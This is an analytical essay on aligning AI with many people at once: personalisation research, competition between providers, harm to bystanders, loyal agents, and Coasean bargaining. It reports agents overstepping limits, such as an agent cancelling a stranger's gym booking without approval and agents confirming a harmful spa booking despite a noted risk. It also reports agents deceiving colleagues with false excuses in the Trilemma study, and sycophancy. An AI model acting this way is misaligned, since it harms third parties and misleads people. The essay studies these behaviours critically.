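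In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) try to cover a much wider range of tastes. Their dataset, AlignX, contains over 1.3 million examples, about 93% of them from Reddit. It describes preferences along 90 dimensions, drawn from theories of personality and human needs, alignment research, and the interest tags on social platforms. On each dimension, a person can want more, want less or be neutral. Each example combines a post and two replies with a persona, which can include the user's past writing, her earlier choices between replies, and a short description of her.

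Li and colleagues trained one model to read the persona directly, and another to answer from a list of preferences that a language model extracts from the persona. They compared both with general-purpose models on four benchmarks. The score is how often a model leans further than a reference model towards the reply the user prefers, so guessing would score about 50%. They report an average accuracy gain of 17.06%.

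The trained models do respond to the persona. When the researchers reversed users' preferences on one benchmark, both models reversed about 60% of their choices, while the general-purpose models reversed 5% to 15%. But in other tests the trained models' accuracy was closer to chance. It was about 54% with two past examples of a user's behaviour, and the better model reached 59% with 16. After further training on two new dimensions, humour and pragmatism, the AlignX models scored just under 54%, compared with 52% for a model that had skipped the AlignX training. Increasing the training set fourteenfold lowered the first model's score on two outside benchmarks, from about 77% on each to 68% and 63%.

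Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of evidence the model has. On AlignX's own test set, the first model scored 91% when given a written description of the user, but only about 60% when given her posts or past choices. The descriptions are unusually informative because a language model writes them by comparing the same two replies that the user is choosing between. The 60% figure is therefore a better guide to what a system could learn from ordinary use, though it may still be too high. The source data are anonymous, so Li and colleagues assembled each user's history from posts that showed similar preferences. One "user" may therefore combine the writing of several people and have fewer contradictions than a real person would.

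When the researchers gave the second model the correct list of preferences, its accuracy rose from 71% to 91%. Working out someone's tastes from their behaviour is still hard, and harder than writing to suit tastes that are already known.

### Offering several answers

When a user's preferences are unknown, a system can show her several answers and let her choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, compare a model that writes k answers to a request with a rival that writes one. The first model's win rate is the chance that a random user likes at least one of its k answers as much as the rival's. They prove that a suitable model can guarantee a win rate of k/(k+1) against every possible rival, and that no method can guarantee more in general. The guarantee is 50% for one answer, 80% for four and 90% for nine.

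The argument starts with k+1 answers drawn independently from the same model, one of which is treated as the rival's. No draw has an advantage, so the rival's answer is the user's clear favourite at most 1/(k+1) of the time. A model that shows k answers therefore wins at least k/(k+1) of the time against a single answer of its own. Cai and Zheng show that a model can keep this guarantee against any other rival, even one that specialises in answers the model neglects. Their proof uses a game among k+1 players, each trying to beat all the others' answers at once. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same model and nobody can gain by switching, so no rival can beat k answers from that model more often than another copy of it would.

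The upper limit is easiest to see if there are very many possible answers and every ranking of them is equally common among users. Whichever k answers the model shows, one user in k+1 will prefer any given answer it leaves out to all k shown.

Ordinary training can produce a model whose extra answers add nothing. Suppose 51% of users prefer a direct answer and 49% a cautious one. Nash learning then produces a model that is always direct, since a direct answer wins most comparisons. If the model gives four answers, all four are direct, and 49% of users still prefer a cautious rival. If it instead wrote each kind about half the time, all four answers would be direct only about one time in 16. The cautious rival would then win only among the 49% who prefer caution, or about 3% of the time overall.

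This variety hurts users if they see fewer answers than the developer planned for. If a model designed to show nine answers shows only one, Cai and Zheng's guarantee falls to 10%. The comparison also gives the model more attempts than its rival. If the rival draws nine answers too, the best guarantee for nine is back to 50%. The equilibrium always exists, but there is no general proof that models trained against copies of themselves will reach it when k is more than one.

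Users also have to choose among the answers, and few would read nine versions of every email. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small helper model could choose for them, but it would have to know each user's tastes, which was difficult for the AlignX models. A choice of answers also doesn't help with shared outcomes, since a town shown nine plans for its common can carry out only one.

### How other users affect the result

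A system that adapts to each user still has to start with a guess about what that user wants, and the guess comes from other people. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how this affects someone trying to steer a shared system, such as a music service that earns more the longer people listen. Suppose a listener wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She can decide whether to play a suggestion, but once the singer is playing, she listens for longer than she meant to. The service can't see what she intends, so it starts from the mix of listeners in the population and updates its guess whenever she accepts or refuses a suggestion.

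In this model, the service's best policy works like a weighted vote. Each type of listener contributes an amount that depends on how common the type is and how it behaves, and the service suggests the singer if the total is zero or more. If listeners like her are common enough, they can bring the total below zero, and the service suggests calm music instead. If they aren't, she has to refuse the singer's songs until the service identifies her as different, giving up songs she would have enjoyed. Two people with identical tastes can therefore have to do very different amounts of work, depending on who else uses the service.

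Refusing is worthwhile only for a listener who plans far enough ahead. If calm music is worth r_b to her and the singer r_a, and listeners like her are too rare to sway the total, her planning horizon must be longer than r_b/(r_b − r_a) suggestions, which is five when r_b = 10 and r_a = 8. A listener with a shorter horizon will give in and keep playing the singer, which suits the service.

Shirali finds that even a small signal that takes some effort to send makes steering easier. Suppose the singer holds the listener's attention for twice as long as calm music does, and the service adds a "not now" button that lowers the listener's payoff by 1 when she presses it. The horizon she needs falls from 5 suggestions to 3.5. The model simplifies by assuming that listeners know exactly what each kind of music is worth to them and that the service knows how every type of listener behaves. Real users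 have to discover both what they want and how the system will react.

### Competition between providers

Reisman and Whitt warn that companies may have their own reasons for serving users badly. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when competition can correct for this. In their model, each provider first commits to how its AI will behave. Each user then picks the provider that serves her best, talks to its AI and decides what to do. The providers care about those decisions. For instance, a drug company that offers a medical AI would like doctors to prescribe its products.

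The main condition, weak market alignment, doesn't require any provider to share a user's goals. It requires that each provider's interests split into a separate piece for each user, and that some weighted sum of the providers' pieces for each user match what that user wants. For example, if a doctor wants drugs that are effective and cheap, one provider might gain when she prescribes effective drugs and another when she prescribes cheap ones. A weighted sum of their interests then matches her goals, although neither provider's interests match them alone.

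If providers can treat each user differently, competition gives every user nearly the result she would get from a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share. Collina and colleagues prove this by contradiction. They assume that a user is getting poor advice in a market where no provider can gain by changing its offer. Any provider could win her over by offering the best advice that the shared information allows. Her benefit from better advice is a weighted sum of the providers' benefits, so at least one provider would profit from making that offer, which contradicts the assumption.

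The guarantee can fail if each provider must offer everyone the same policy, as with a model anyone can download. In one example, two users need the same information. The first provider gains 1 if the first user learns the truth and 3 if the second user stays uninformed. The second provider has the same payoffs with the users swapped. A provider that informs one user informs both, so it gets 1 for revealing the truth and 3 for staying silent. If both providers stay silent, neither can gain by changing, and the users learn nothing. If the providers could personalise their policies, each would inform the user it gains from informing.

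Giving every user the same policy can still work, but only under stronger conditions. Each provider's interests must be a weighted sum of the users' interests, and every user must count in at least one provider's sum. There must also be either a single policy that is best for everybody, such as revealing everything, or enough rounds of conversation for users to spend the first one identifying themselves, which is personalisation in another form. Even then, one new user can undo the guarantee if a provider would rather keep everyone uninformed than inform her. With personalisation, existing users keep their guarantee whoever joins.

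Collina and colleagues tested whether such conditions are realistic using American survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Weighted combinations of models matched the groups' opinions better than the best single model did. Adding models improved the match, though some groups were still harder to match than others. Errors for the stronger condition were 30% to 40% larger. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is indirect because the tests measured average errors, while the theorems depend on the worst case, and the models weren't competing for users.

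The theorems also assume that users can tell which provider serves them best. The GPT-4o episode casts doubt on this, since the people who tried the flattering version seemed to like it. The model further assumes that each user's welfare depends only on the facts and her own decisions. In the model, a doctor's choice of drug affects the doctor but no patient, so the guarantee doesn't cover effects on bystanders.

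### Common limits

A system that knows a user well enough to serve her also knows enough to exploit her. Gârbacea favours personalisation but takes this risk seriously. A profile of the user's values and weaknesses shows which arguments and emotional appeals will work on her, and a company could use it to shift her preferences gradually towards whatever is profitable. Her privacy is at risk even if she never states anything sensitive, because a model can infer her politics, health or finances from apparently harmless preferences about style and content. An assistant that selects and summarises her news can leave out whatever she disagrees with, and if everyone has such an assistant, people may lose the common knowledge that public debate requires. A system that fits her current values too closely may also remove the challenges that would have led her to rethink them.

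Gârbacea answers some objections better than others. Gârbacea responds to the scarcity of data by pointing out that some methods need only a few examples, and PAL supports this for simple preferences. The response to concerns about manipulation is that training every assistant towards majority tastes also manipulates people, by making them more alike. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Pooling may well have this effect, but that doesn't make a detailed psychological profile any safer to hold. An assistant that has learned to flatter will probably do it better if it knows what its user wants to hear.

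The more substantial reply is bounded personalisation, in which a system adapts to its user within limits that are the same for everyone.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapt to the user | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Topics that involve moral or political values, emotionally charged conversations, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety information, content that harms third parties |

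The test is whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects other people. Users could see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and the system would have to show them some views they don't already hold.

This resembles the distinction between private outputs and shared outcomes, and is hard to apply for the same reason. Gârbacea says a system may adapt emphasis, among other things. But if millions of news summaries each emphasise what their reader already believes, together they affect people who never read one, as happened with Mark's social network.

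Somebody also has to set the limits, and these can't vary from user to user. Suppose one user wants jokes about a religious figure, and another believes that such jokes harm the people who revere him. The first would put the matter in the top row of the table, and the second would put it in the bottom row. Giving each user their own setting would favour the first user's view. Gârbacea proposes setting the limits through "transparent deliberation and contestable processes", and compares this to the way legal systems make rules for people who hold different values. For now, AI companies set them, with some advice from the public. Personalisation can remove the need to settle disputes about tone and length, but disputes about harm to others still need a common answer, and therefore an aggregation rule or some other procedure for reaching one.

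### A world for each person

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has suggested a way to avoid even these disputes. *Personal Universes* (2019) divides the task of aligning AI with humanity into learning each person's values, merging them, and building the result into a machine. Yampolskiy assumes that researchers will manage the first and last steps, but thinks that merging is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. He therefore proposes that superintelligent AI run a separate simulated universe for every person.

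Each universe would be realistic enough to pass for the physical world and would keep adjusting to its owner's values. The owner could be a king, a slave or a selfish person among altruists, and could undo any action they regretted. The other inhabitants could be like video game characters, with no experiences of their own, in which case even a cruel owner would hurt nobody. Every outcome that people now share would be settled separately in each universe, so the town could build a road across the common in one resident's universe and keep the common in her neighbour's.

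Yampolskiy claims that this would be strictly better for everybody except those who want other people's values to go unmet. The exception is too narrow, because people also want to be with those they love. A mother may want to live with her real son, who would rather live somewhere else, and her universe can offer her only an imitation of him. Yampolskiy would let people share a universe if they can accept a common set of values, with the option of a "divorce", but acknowledges that each of them would then get less of what they want. He also suggests making people forget that their world is a simulation, which might make the mother content, but she still wouldn't be living with her son.

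Personal agents could satisfy everyone completely only if people had separate worlds, separate resources and no wishes about one another. The simulations can't provide separate resources, because they all depend on the same physical world. Yampolskiy's list of unsolved problems includes how to protect that world from people with extreme preferences, who might sabotage other people's universes, and how a superintelligence should divide resources among the universes. If there isn't enough computing power to give everyone all they could want in their own universe, somebody still has to decide how much each person gets.

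## What does a loyal agent do to people it does not serve?

People with their own agents still share gyms, offices and housing markets with everyone else. In a case that became public in August 2026, an Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his agent whether it could move him to the top. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agent discovered the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's message to its user: "you've moved from #4 to #3 already".

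The man hadn't approved the cancellation, and the agent couldn't reverse it. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), links the case to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what its user intended. But the stranger would have lost the place even if the man had approved. Moving him from fourth to first by permitted means would also have pushed three other people down.

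### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, reduce the problem to one assistant, one user and one bystander, all simulated. They wanted a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the bystander's goals, because an assistant usually won't know them. They chose empowerment, which measures how much a person's own actions influence which future states come about. Formally, it is the mutual information between a person's next H actions and the state H steps later, given the present state s:

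E(s) = I(A_0, ..., A_(H−1); S_H | S_0 = s)

Mutual information measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose the bystander stands where four corridors meet and is equally likely to try any of them. If all four are open, her choice determines which of four places she ends up in, and her empowerment is 2 bits. If the assistant leaves boxes in two of the corridors, two of her choices keep her where she is, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If all four are blocked, it is zero.

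A person's empowerment depends on how much her actions influence which state she ends up in, not just on how many states she could reach. If a lift stops at a random floor whichever button a passenger presses, she can still end up on any floor, but her empowerment is zero because her choice of button has no effect. Some earlier measures of an AI system's side effects track only which states remain reachable, so they would miss this loss of control.

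Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, giving later steps slightly less weight, and call the total J_B. Bystander disempowerment is the fall in this total when a trained assistant replaces a reference assistant:

D_B = J_B(reference) − J_B(trained)

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is above zero. Its training rewards it only for helping the user, so any loss to the bystander is an externality.

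### How repeated trade-offs produce a net loss

Some of an assistant's moves help both people, and some help neither. Yang and colleagues define a local tradeoff action as one that raises the user's expected empowerment over the rest of the episode by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, compared with the reference assistant. Closing off a narrow passage can have this effect. They write η for how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference would, added up over the states it visits, and ε for the most that all its other behaviour can give back to the bystander. Their theorem is that the bystander loses on balance if:

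η × δ_B > ε

If the assistant makes ten extra moves of this kind and each takes 0.2 bits from the bystander, she loses 2 bits in total. If its other behaviour can return at most 1.5 bits, she ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. If it could return 3 bits, the theorem does not determine whether she ends up worse off.

The user's gain, δ_U, doesn't appear in the condition. An assistant trained for the user would choose these moves because of that gain, but a move that benefits the user only trivially can harm the bystander as much as one that benefits the user a lot.

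The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, and most of the difficulty is in finding ε, the bound on everything else the assistant does for the bystander. Anyone who could find that bound would already know much about the bystander's net gain or loss. Each δ_B also includes effects over the rest of the episode, so one lasting blockage can be counted at several steps, and ε has to be large enough to offset the repeated counting. The experiments measure the bystander's loss directly and don't estimate δ_B or ε.

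### Four hundred gridworlds

The experiments use 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, score a point, and get a new goal somewhere else. Each episode lasts 50 steps. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts at random, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability.

Assistants were trained on two objectives. Under empowerment maximisation, the assistant tries to increase the user's influence over where she will be three steps later, without knowing her goal. Under goal inference, it works out where she is heading and helps her get there. The reference assistant chooses its moves at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with standard errors.

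| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box, without having a body on the grid | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

The choice of objective made no significant difference for the two assistants with bodies, but it made a large difference for the two without, even though both objectives were tested on the same layouts. The harm therefore depends on what the assistant learns to pursue as well as on how crowded the grid is.

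The power to freeze people produced the widest gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with that goal, and freezing her removes the noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant has less reason to freeze her because its score comes from simulated futures in which she wanders at random, so it already allows for her movements. Its restraint is a by-product of how the score is calculated, and a different calculation might not produce it.

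A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. Under empowerment maximisation, the rate fell significantly, from 56% to 31%, when the assistant lost its body and gained the ability to move any box. Yang and colleagues think an assistant with more ways to help its user is less likely to happen to choose one that hurts the bystander. An assistant without a body also can't block anyone's path. Under goal inference, the same change made no significant difference. The further fall from 31% to 27% is well within sampling error.

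Yang and colleagues then examined the layouts where the bystander lost the most, and found that the cause depended on what the assistant could do. When the assistant could only push boxes, it moved them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on the goal square for the rest of the episode. This happened only under empowerment maximisation. When the assistant could also pull, it gathered boxes from the sides of the grid into a narrow bottleneck and stood there until the user came that way, though not in every training run.

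In the third case, the bystander began the episode trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The assistant that could freeze people froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tried this by maximising J_U + J_B, which gives equal weight to the user's total empowerment and the bystander's. They used a different task, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal, and 110 layouts with different key and goal positions. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts.

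The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. In one layout described in detail, both people still did better than with the random assistant. But a user would have a reason to choose a fully partisan assistant over the joint one.

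Yang and colleagues point out two difficulties. The first is choosing how much weight to give each person's empowerment, since there is no correct answer to check against. With equal weights, a bit of influence counts the same for everyone, whatever each person is trying to do. A hospital robot carrying blood to an emergency should probably block a visitor's way if it has to, and a robot carrying coffee shouldn't, but the visitor loses the same amount of empowerment in both cases. Harsanyi's weights on utility are undetermined in the same way.

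The other difficulty is that the assistant must know what each bystander could do. If it assumes that everyone can climb stairs, it will calculate that a person in a wheelchair loses nothing when it blocks the ramp. Over months of living with its owner, a robot might learn what she can do, but it may see a bystander for only a few seconds, and there may be many bystanders at once.

Some losses of empowerment are harmless or deserved. Locking a door disempowers burglars, and buying the last concert ticket reduces everyone else's options. An assistant that tried to avoid every such loss would do very little for its user.

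### What simulated bystanders can show

The gridworlds show that an assistant can harm a bystander without being rewarded for it and without knowing what she wants, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. Three agents and several boxes share 25 squares, so they get in one another's way far more than people in most offices do. The layout generator also starts the user where boxes can trap her and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's route. As a result, the user tends to need help, while the bystander usually starts with freedom that the assistant can take away.

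The rates are hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues don't state how large a loss had to be for a layout to count. If any loss counted, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would disempower her in about half the layouts by chance. Five of the eight rates are near that level, between 43% and 61%, though chance can't explain the 96%. The two lowest rates, 27% and 31%, would mean that the trained assistant usually left the bystander no worse off than the random one did, again assuming any loss counted.

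The use of a random assistant as the reference also affects the results. The random assistant sometimes frees the bystander by accidentally moving a box that traps her, so an assistant that leaves her trapped looks harmful by comparison, even though she is no worse off than she would be with no assistant. In the last row of the table, the random assistant presumably freezes her at random, which sets a low standard. That may explain part of the 27%, and it makes the 96% more striking.

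The experiments also estimate empowerment more crudely than the definition suggests. A bystander who always takes the shortest route hardly varies her actions, so by the strict definition she would have little empowerment even on an open grid. Yang and colleagues instead simulate each of her possible first moves, followed by two steps in which everyone moves at random. This method detects a box in her path but can miss an assistant that would block her whichever way she turned, because the simulated assistant moves at random.

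Real bystanders also respond to what happens to them. In *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026), participants shared a virtual space with a robot whose "consideration" the researchers could adjust. At a low setting, the robot obstructed people's paths and they moved out of its way, while at a higher setting it didn't obstruct them. Adapting can reduce a bystander's loss, but it can also hide the loss. If a team stops trying to book a meeting room because a manager's agent always gets it first, the team will no longer appear in any record of failed bookings.

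### How language-model agents treat third parties

Researchers have tested language-model agents on more realistic tasks, but measured particular harms rather than empowerment. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which an innocent request can harm someone outside the conversation. In one, a colleague wants a spa session booked for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40°C, and another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38°C.

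General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. The agents had almost always opened the page that contained the decisive fact. Agents that reasoned first often wrote down the conflict and confirmed the booking anyway.

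This is weak evidence that agents favour their users, since the user gains nothing from endangering Mei. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget limits, the agents ignored the budget limits somewhat more often than they had the safety limits. The main fault seems to be that agents tend to finish the task without acting on what is on the screen. This still puts bystanders at risk, because the warning worked far better when it came from the user, and bystanders can't control what the user writes.

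Claude and GPT models did the harmful thing in at most 3.6% of runs. Three of the five versions tested were also much less useful, completing only 24.2% to 65.5% of the same tasks when they were safe. But GPT-6.1-sol, on a low reasoning setting, completed 83.6% of the safe tasks and did the harmful thing in only 3.6% of runs. An agent therefore doesn't have to neglect its user to protect other people.

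Vague instructions increase the risk. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 11 models took unauthorised actions, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of 2,211 runs of email, calendar and ticket tasks. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous tasks and averaged 8.4% for the others. The count includes mistakes such as changing the wrong item, which may hurt only the user.

Chatbots can also take their user's side in what they advise. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a test of flattery that looks for "moral sycophancy", meaning that a model supports the user in a moral conflict whichever side the user is on. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found in experiments with 1,604 people that flattery made them less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. Part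 of that harm falls on the other party, who isn't in the conversation to give another version of events.

Users reasonably expect some partiality from their agents. An agent selling a car for its user shouldn't tell the buyer the lowest price the user would accept. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, count an agent as failing if it reveals such secrets, gives in to the other side's pressure, or refuses its principal's reasonable requests. Nine of the 13 models they tested failed at most 19.5% of the time. Another project, *Loyal Agents* (2026), trains agents to protect their principals' private information and resist manipulation by outsiders.

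Li and Shi's definition of success protects some third parties, since an agent also fails if it names a confidential witness. But an agent could meet that definition while misleading the buyer about the car. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining agents and warns that the same risk can arise wherever developers train agents to maximise financial gain.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an agent should be loyal to its principal except where this would mean breaking the law. That would rule out fraud, but not booking every free meeting room. People who have been wronged must also be able to find out about it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) identified effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, and the people affected rarely received notice or had a way to challenge what the agent did.

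*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) provides stronger evidence that agents favour their users. In its simulated workplace, Alice and Carol each have an agent that must help divide two tasks among four colleagues. Either Alice or Carol has to work with Bob, but both privately refuse because he has harassed them. Their agents learn this from private messages. The agents are told not to reveal the messages, but nobody tells them to lie, and another agent keeps pressing them for reasons.

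Seven open-weight models played these two roles in 70 runs, which gives 140 agents. Of these, 135 tried to keep their user away from Bob, and 107 of them misled their colleagues. Forty-one made false claims, such as that their user was well prepared for the other task, and 66 offered a true consideration as if it were the real reason. In a separate comparison, adding an instruction never to lie on the user's behalf didn't reduce either kind of deception.

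A further experiment shows that the user's private wish caused this behavior. Alice's agent could accept a movable appointment at four o'clock and then cite it as a reason to avoid Bob's meeting. GPT-5.6-sol did so in eight of ten runs, but Claude Sonnet 5 rarely did. When Alice did not want to avoid Bob, agents usually offered to move the appointment instead.

These results come from one scenario, and Taraz and colleagues don't claim that the rates apply elsewhere. The scenario also makes the deception unusually easy to sympathize with, since keeping Alice away from a man who harassed her is a legitimate aim and her reasons are private. But an agent could have stayed honest by declining to explain, as did most of the 28 that didn't deceive anyone.

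Carol has more to lose than the colleagues who only hear a false excuse, because she has to work with Bob if Alice's agent succeeds. In a related set of runs, Alice's agent could read that Carol shared Alice's concern. It made a cooperative gesture towards Carol in 74 of 105 runs, but in 26 it urged her to take the task with Bob without any such gesture. Some of these agents had acknowledged the shared concern in their reasoning and still treated protecting Alice as their only duty. Unlike the stranger on the gym's waiting list, Carol had her own agent to argue back. Only 16 of the 70 runs in the main experiment ended with both tasks properly staffed.

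## What happens when everyone has a loyal agent?

Suppose 1,000 people each have an agent that serves them perfectly. Each agent can take an action that gives its user 1 unit of benefit but does 2 units of harm, spread equally over all 1,000 people. For example, it might contact every builder in town instead of three, which gets its user a slightly better quote but slows down replies to everyone. The user's share of the harm is 0.002 units, so the action leaves her 0.998 units better off.

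She gains this much whatever the other agents do, so every loyal agent acts. The costs then add up to 2,000, or 2 per person, and every user ends up at −1. If all the agents had held back, every user would be at 0. But an agent that held back alone would leave its user at −1.998 and save each other person only 0.002.

No agent in this example misunderstood its user or made any other mistake. In Yang and colleagues' gridworlds, the bystander lost out to someone else's assistant. Here, each of the 1,000 people has an assistant and is also a bystander to the other 999 people's assistants.

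The result depends on the action doing more harm than good. If the total harm were 0.5 instead of 2, every user would end up at 0.5, so giving everyone an agent would be a clear improvement. Much of what agents do, such as explaining a tax form, probably does little or no harm to other people. The example shows that loyal agents can make everyone worse off, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

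### Aligned agents that fail to cooperate

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) work out what is missing in cases like this. In a delegation game, each principal hands every decision to one agent, and the agents' choices together determine what each principal gets. The agents may value the outcomes differently from their principals. Sourbut and colleagues measure four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

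| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How much of what an agent could get, given the others' choices, it does get |
| **Collective** | How closely the agents' preferences match one another's | How far the agents improve on the worst outcome of everyone acting selfishly |

To measure individual alignment, they first put both sets of utilities on a standard scale. The formula is then:

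individual alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between the principal's utilities and the agent's)

Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.

An example with two self-driving cars illustrates collective capability. Each car can take a motorway worth 6 or a beachfront road worth 2, but loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beachfront road. Each does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither car can gain by changing only its own choice. If one car took the beachfront road, the two would get 6 and 2, an average of 4. Their collective capability is 0 if they average 3 and 1 if they average 4.

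In the commons example, individual alignment and individual capability are both perfect, but collective capability is zero. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this combination can lead to almost the worst possible result. Suppose two agents get 99 each if both hold back and 1 each if both act, while an agent that acts alone gets 100 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other does, an agent gets 1 more by acting, so both act and get 1 each instead of 99. Even when agents want almost the same thing and each plays perfectly, the only equilibrium can still be close to the worst outcome.

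Even perfectly aligned agents that cooperate fully may not maximise their principals' total welfare. They reach an outcome in which no principal could gain without another losing, but there are usually many such outcomes, and which one they reach depends on how much weight each principal gets. When Nadia and Omar shared a heating system, doubling Omar's utilities changed the temperature without changing what he wanted. An agent that doubled them would still be perfectly aligned with him. Good outcomes therefore also require calibration, meaning that the agents weight the principals in the way that maximises their total welfare.

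The main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare can fall below the best achievable. Simplified, it has this form:

loss ≤ misalignment + r × (individual mistakes + failure to cooperate) + miscalibration

Here r converts the agents' units into the principals'. The last term disappears if the weights are right or if all the agents have the same preferences. In simulations of small random games, principals did better as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability. Sourbut and colleagues attribute this to how easily agents can coordinate when there are only about ten possible outcomes.

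The theorem doesn't cover people who have no agent. It also measures how well agents cooperate without explaining what would enable them to. The most ambitious proposal for enabling cooperation is bargaining.

### How bargaining could solve the problem

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle externalities among themselves if bargaining is free and everyone knows who has which rights. Suppose nobody in the commons example may impose losses on others without their consent. To act, an agent would then have to pay the other 999 users 0.002 each, or 1.998 in total. The action is worth only 1 to its own user, so the agent doesn't act.

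If every agent instead has the right to act, users can pay each other to hold their agents back. One agent's action would gain its user 0.998, and the others would lose 1.998, so both sides gain if the others pay her 1.5 not to act. If everyone makes the same deal, each user pays 1.5, receives 1.5 and ends up at 0 instead of −1. Nobody acts under either set of rights. But if the action were worth 3 to one user, she could compensate everyone else and go ahead, whereas a ban would have stopped her.

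Such deals are rare because they cost too much to arrange. Stopping one agent produces a net gain of only 1. If that is one dollar, the deal is worth making only if each of the 999 payments costs less than about a tenth of a cent to arrange.

Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal agents could reduce the cost of bargaining this far. In one of his examples, a parent's agent charges diesel trucks more to enter her street because her child has asthma. A truck's agent compares the charge with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the road. A rule that bans or allows all trucks can't distinguish between these cases, and a planner would never know enough to write one that could.

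Bargaining could also help people who now have little power. A factory can often pollute a poor district because each resident loses too little to justify organising. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming a single price.

He proposes that people settle some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes rather than by price. The state would enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic risks, since nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen. An agent would serve its user within limits set by law and by the company that provides it.

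Others expect similar changes. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisions agents as faithful representatives that negotiate for people and verify that others keep their agreements. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, predict that agents will lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, making new kinds of markets possible. They also expect congestion and less transparent prices, and they treat the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

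*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how to design such markets. Two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for different users could bid for it in a special currency, and the one that gives way could receive a payment to spend on something its user wants more. A separate currency could also partly protect the ordinary economy if trading between agents crashed. The paper discusses auctions for dividing resources fairly and "mission economies" that direct agents towards public goals. But Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to trade in the ordinary economy by default. No single company or user can prevent this, so building markets meant to solve collective problems would itself require collective action.

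Agents can already handle simple bargains. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them with no further human input. In the run that determined what people actually exchanged, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The deals were mostly between one buyer and one seller, over things like a snowboard or a bag of ping-pong balls, and hardly affected anyone else.

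### Rights, wealth and unequal agents

Coase's argument doesn't settle who should pay whom. In the commons example, this doesn't affect anyone's final position because everybody pays and receives the same amount, but it matters a great deal when one side does all the harm. If a factory has the right to pollute, its neighbours must pay for clean air, and if they have the right to clean air, the factory must pay them. Krier calls the choice of who holds the right constitutional, and would start from existing law and let democratic politics change it.

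Krier also accepts that wealth affects the outcome. A poor farmer may sell his right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash, even if the pollution harms him badly. Agents that bargain over prices therefore give more weight to what rich people want. In the terms of delegation games, the agents are badly calibrated even if each is perfectly loyal. Krier suggests vouchers for a basic agent or an equal allowance of computing credits. Either would help equalise the agents, but would do much less to equalise the money they bid with.

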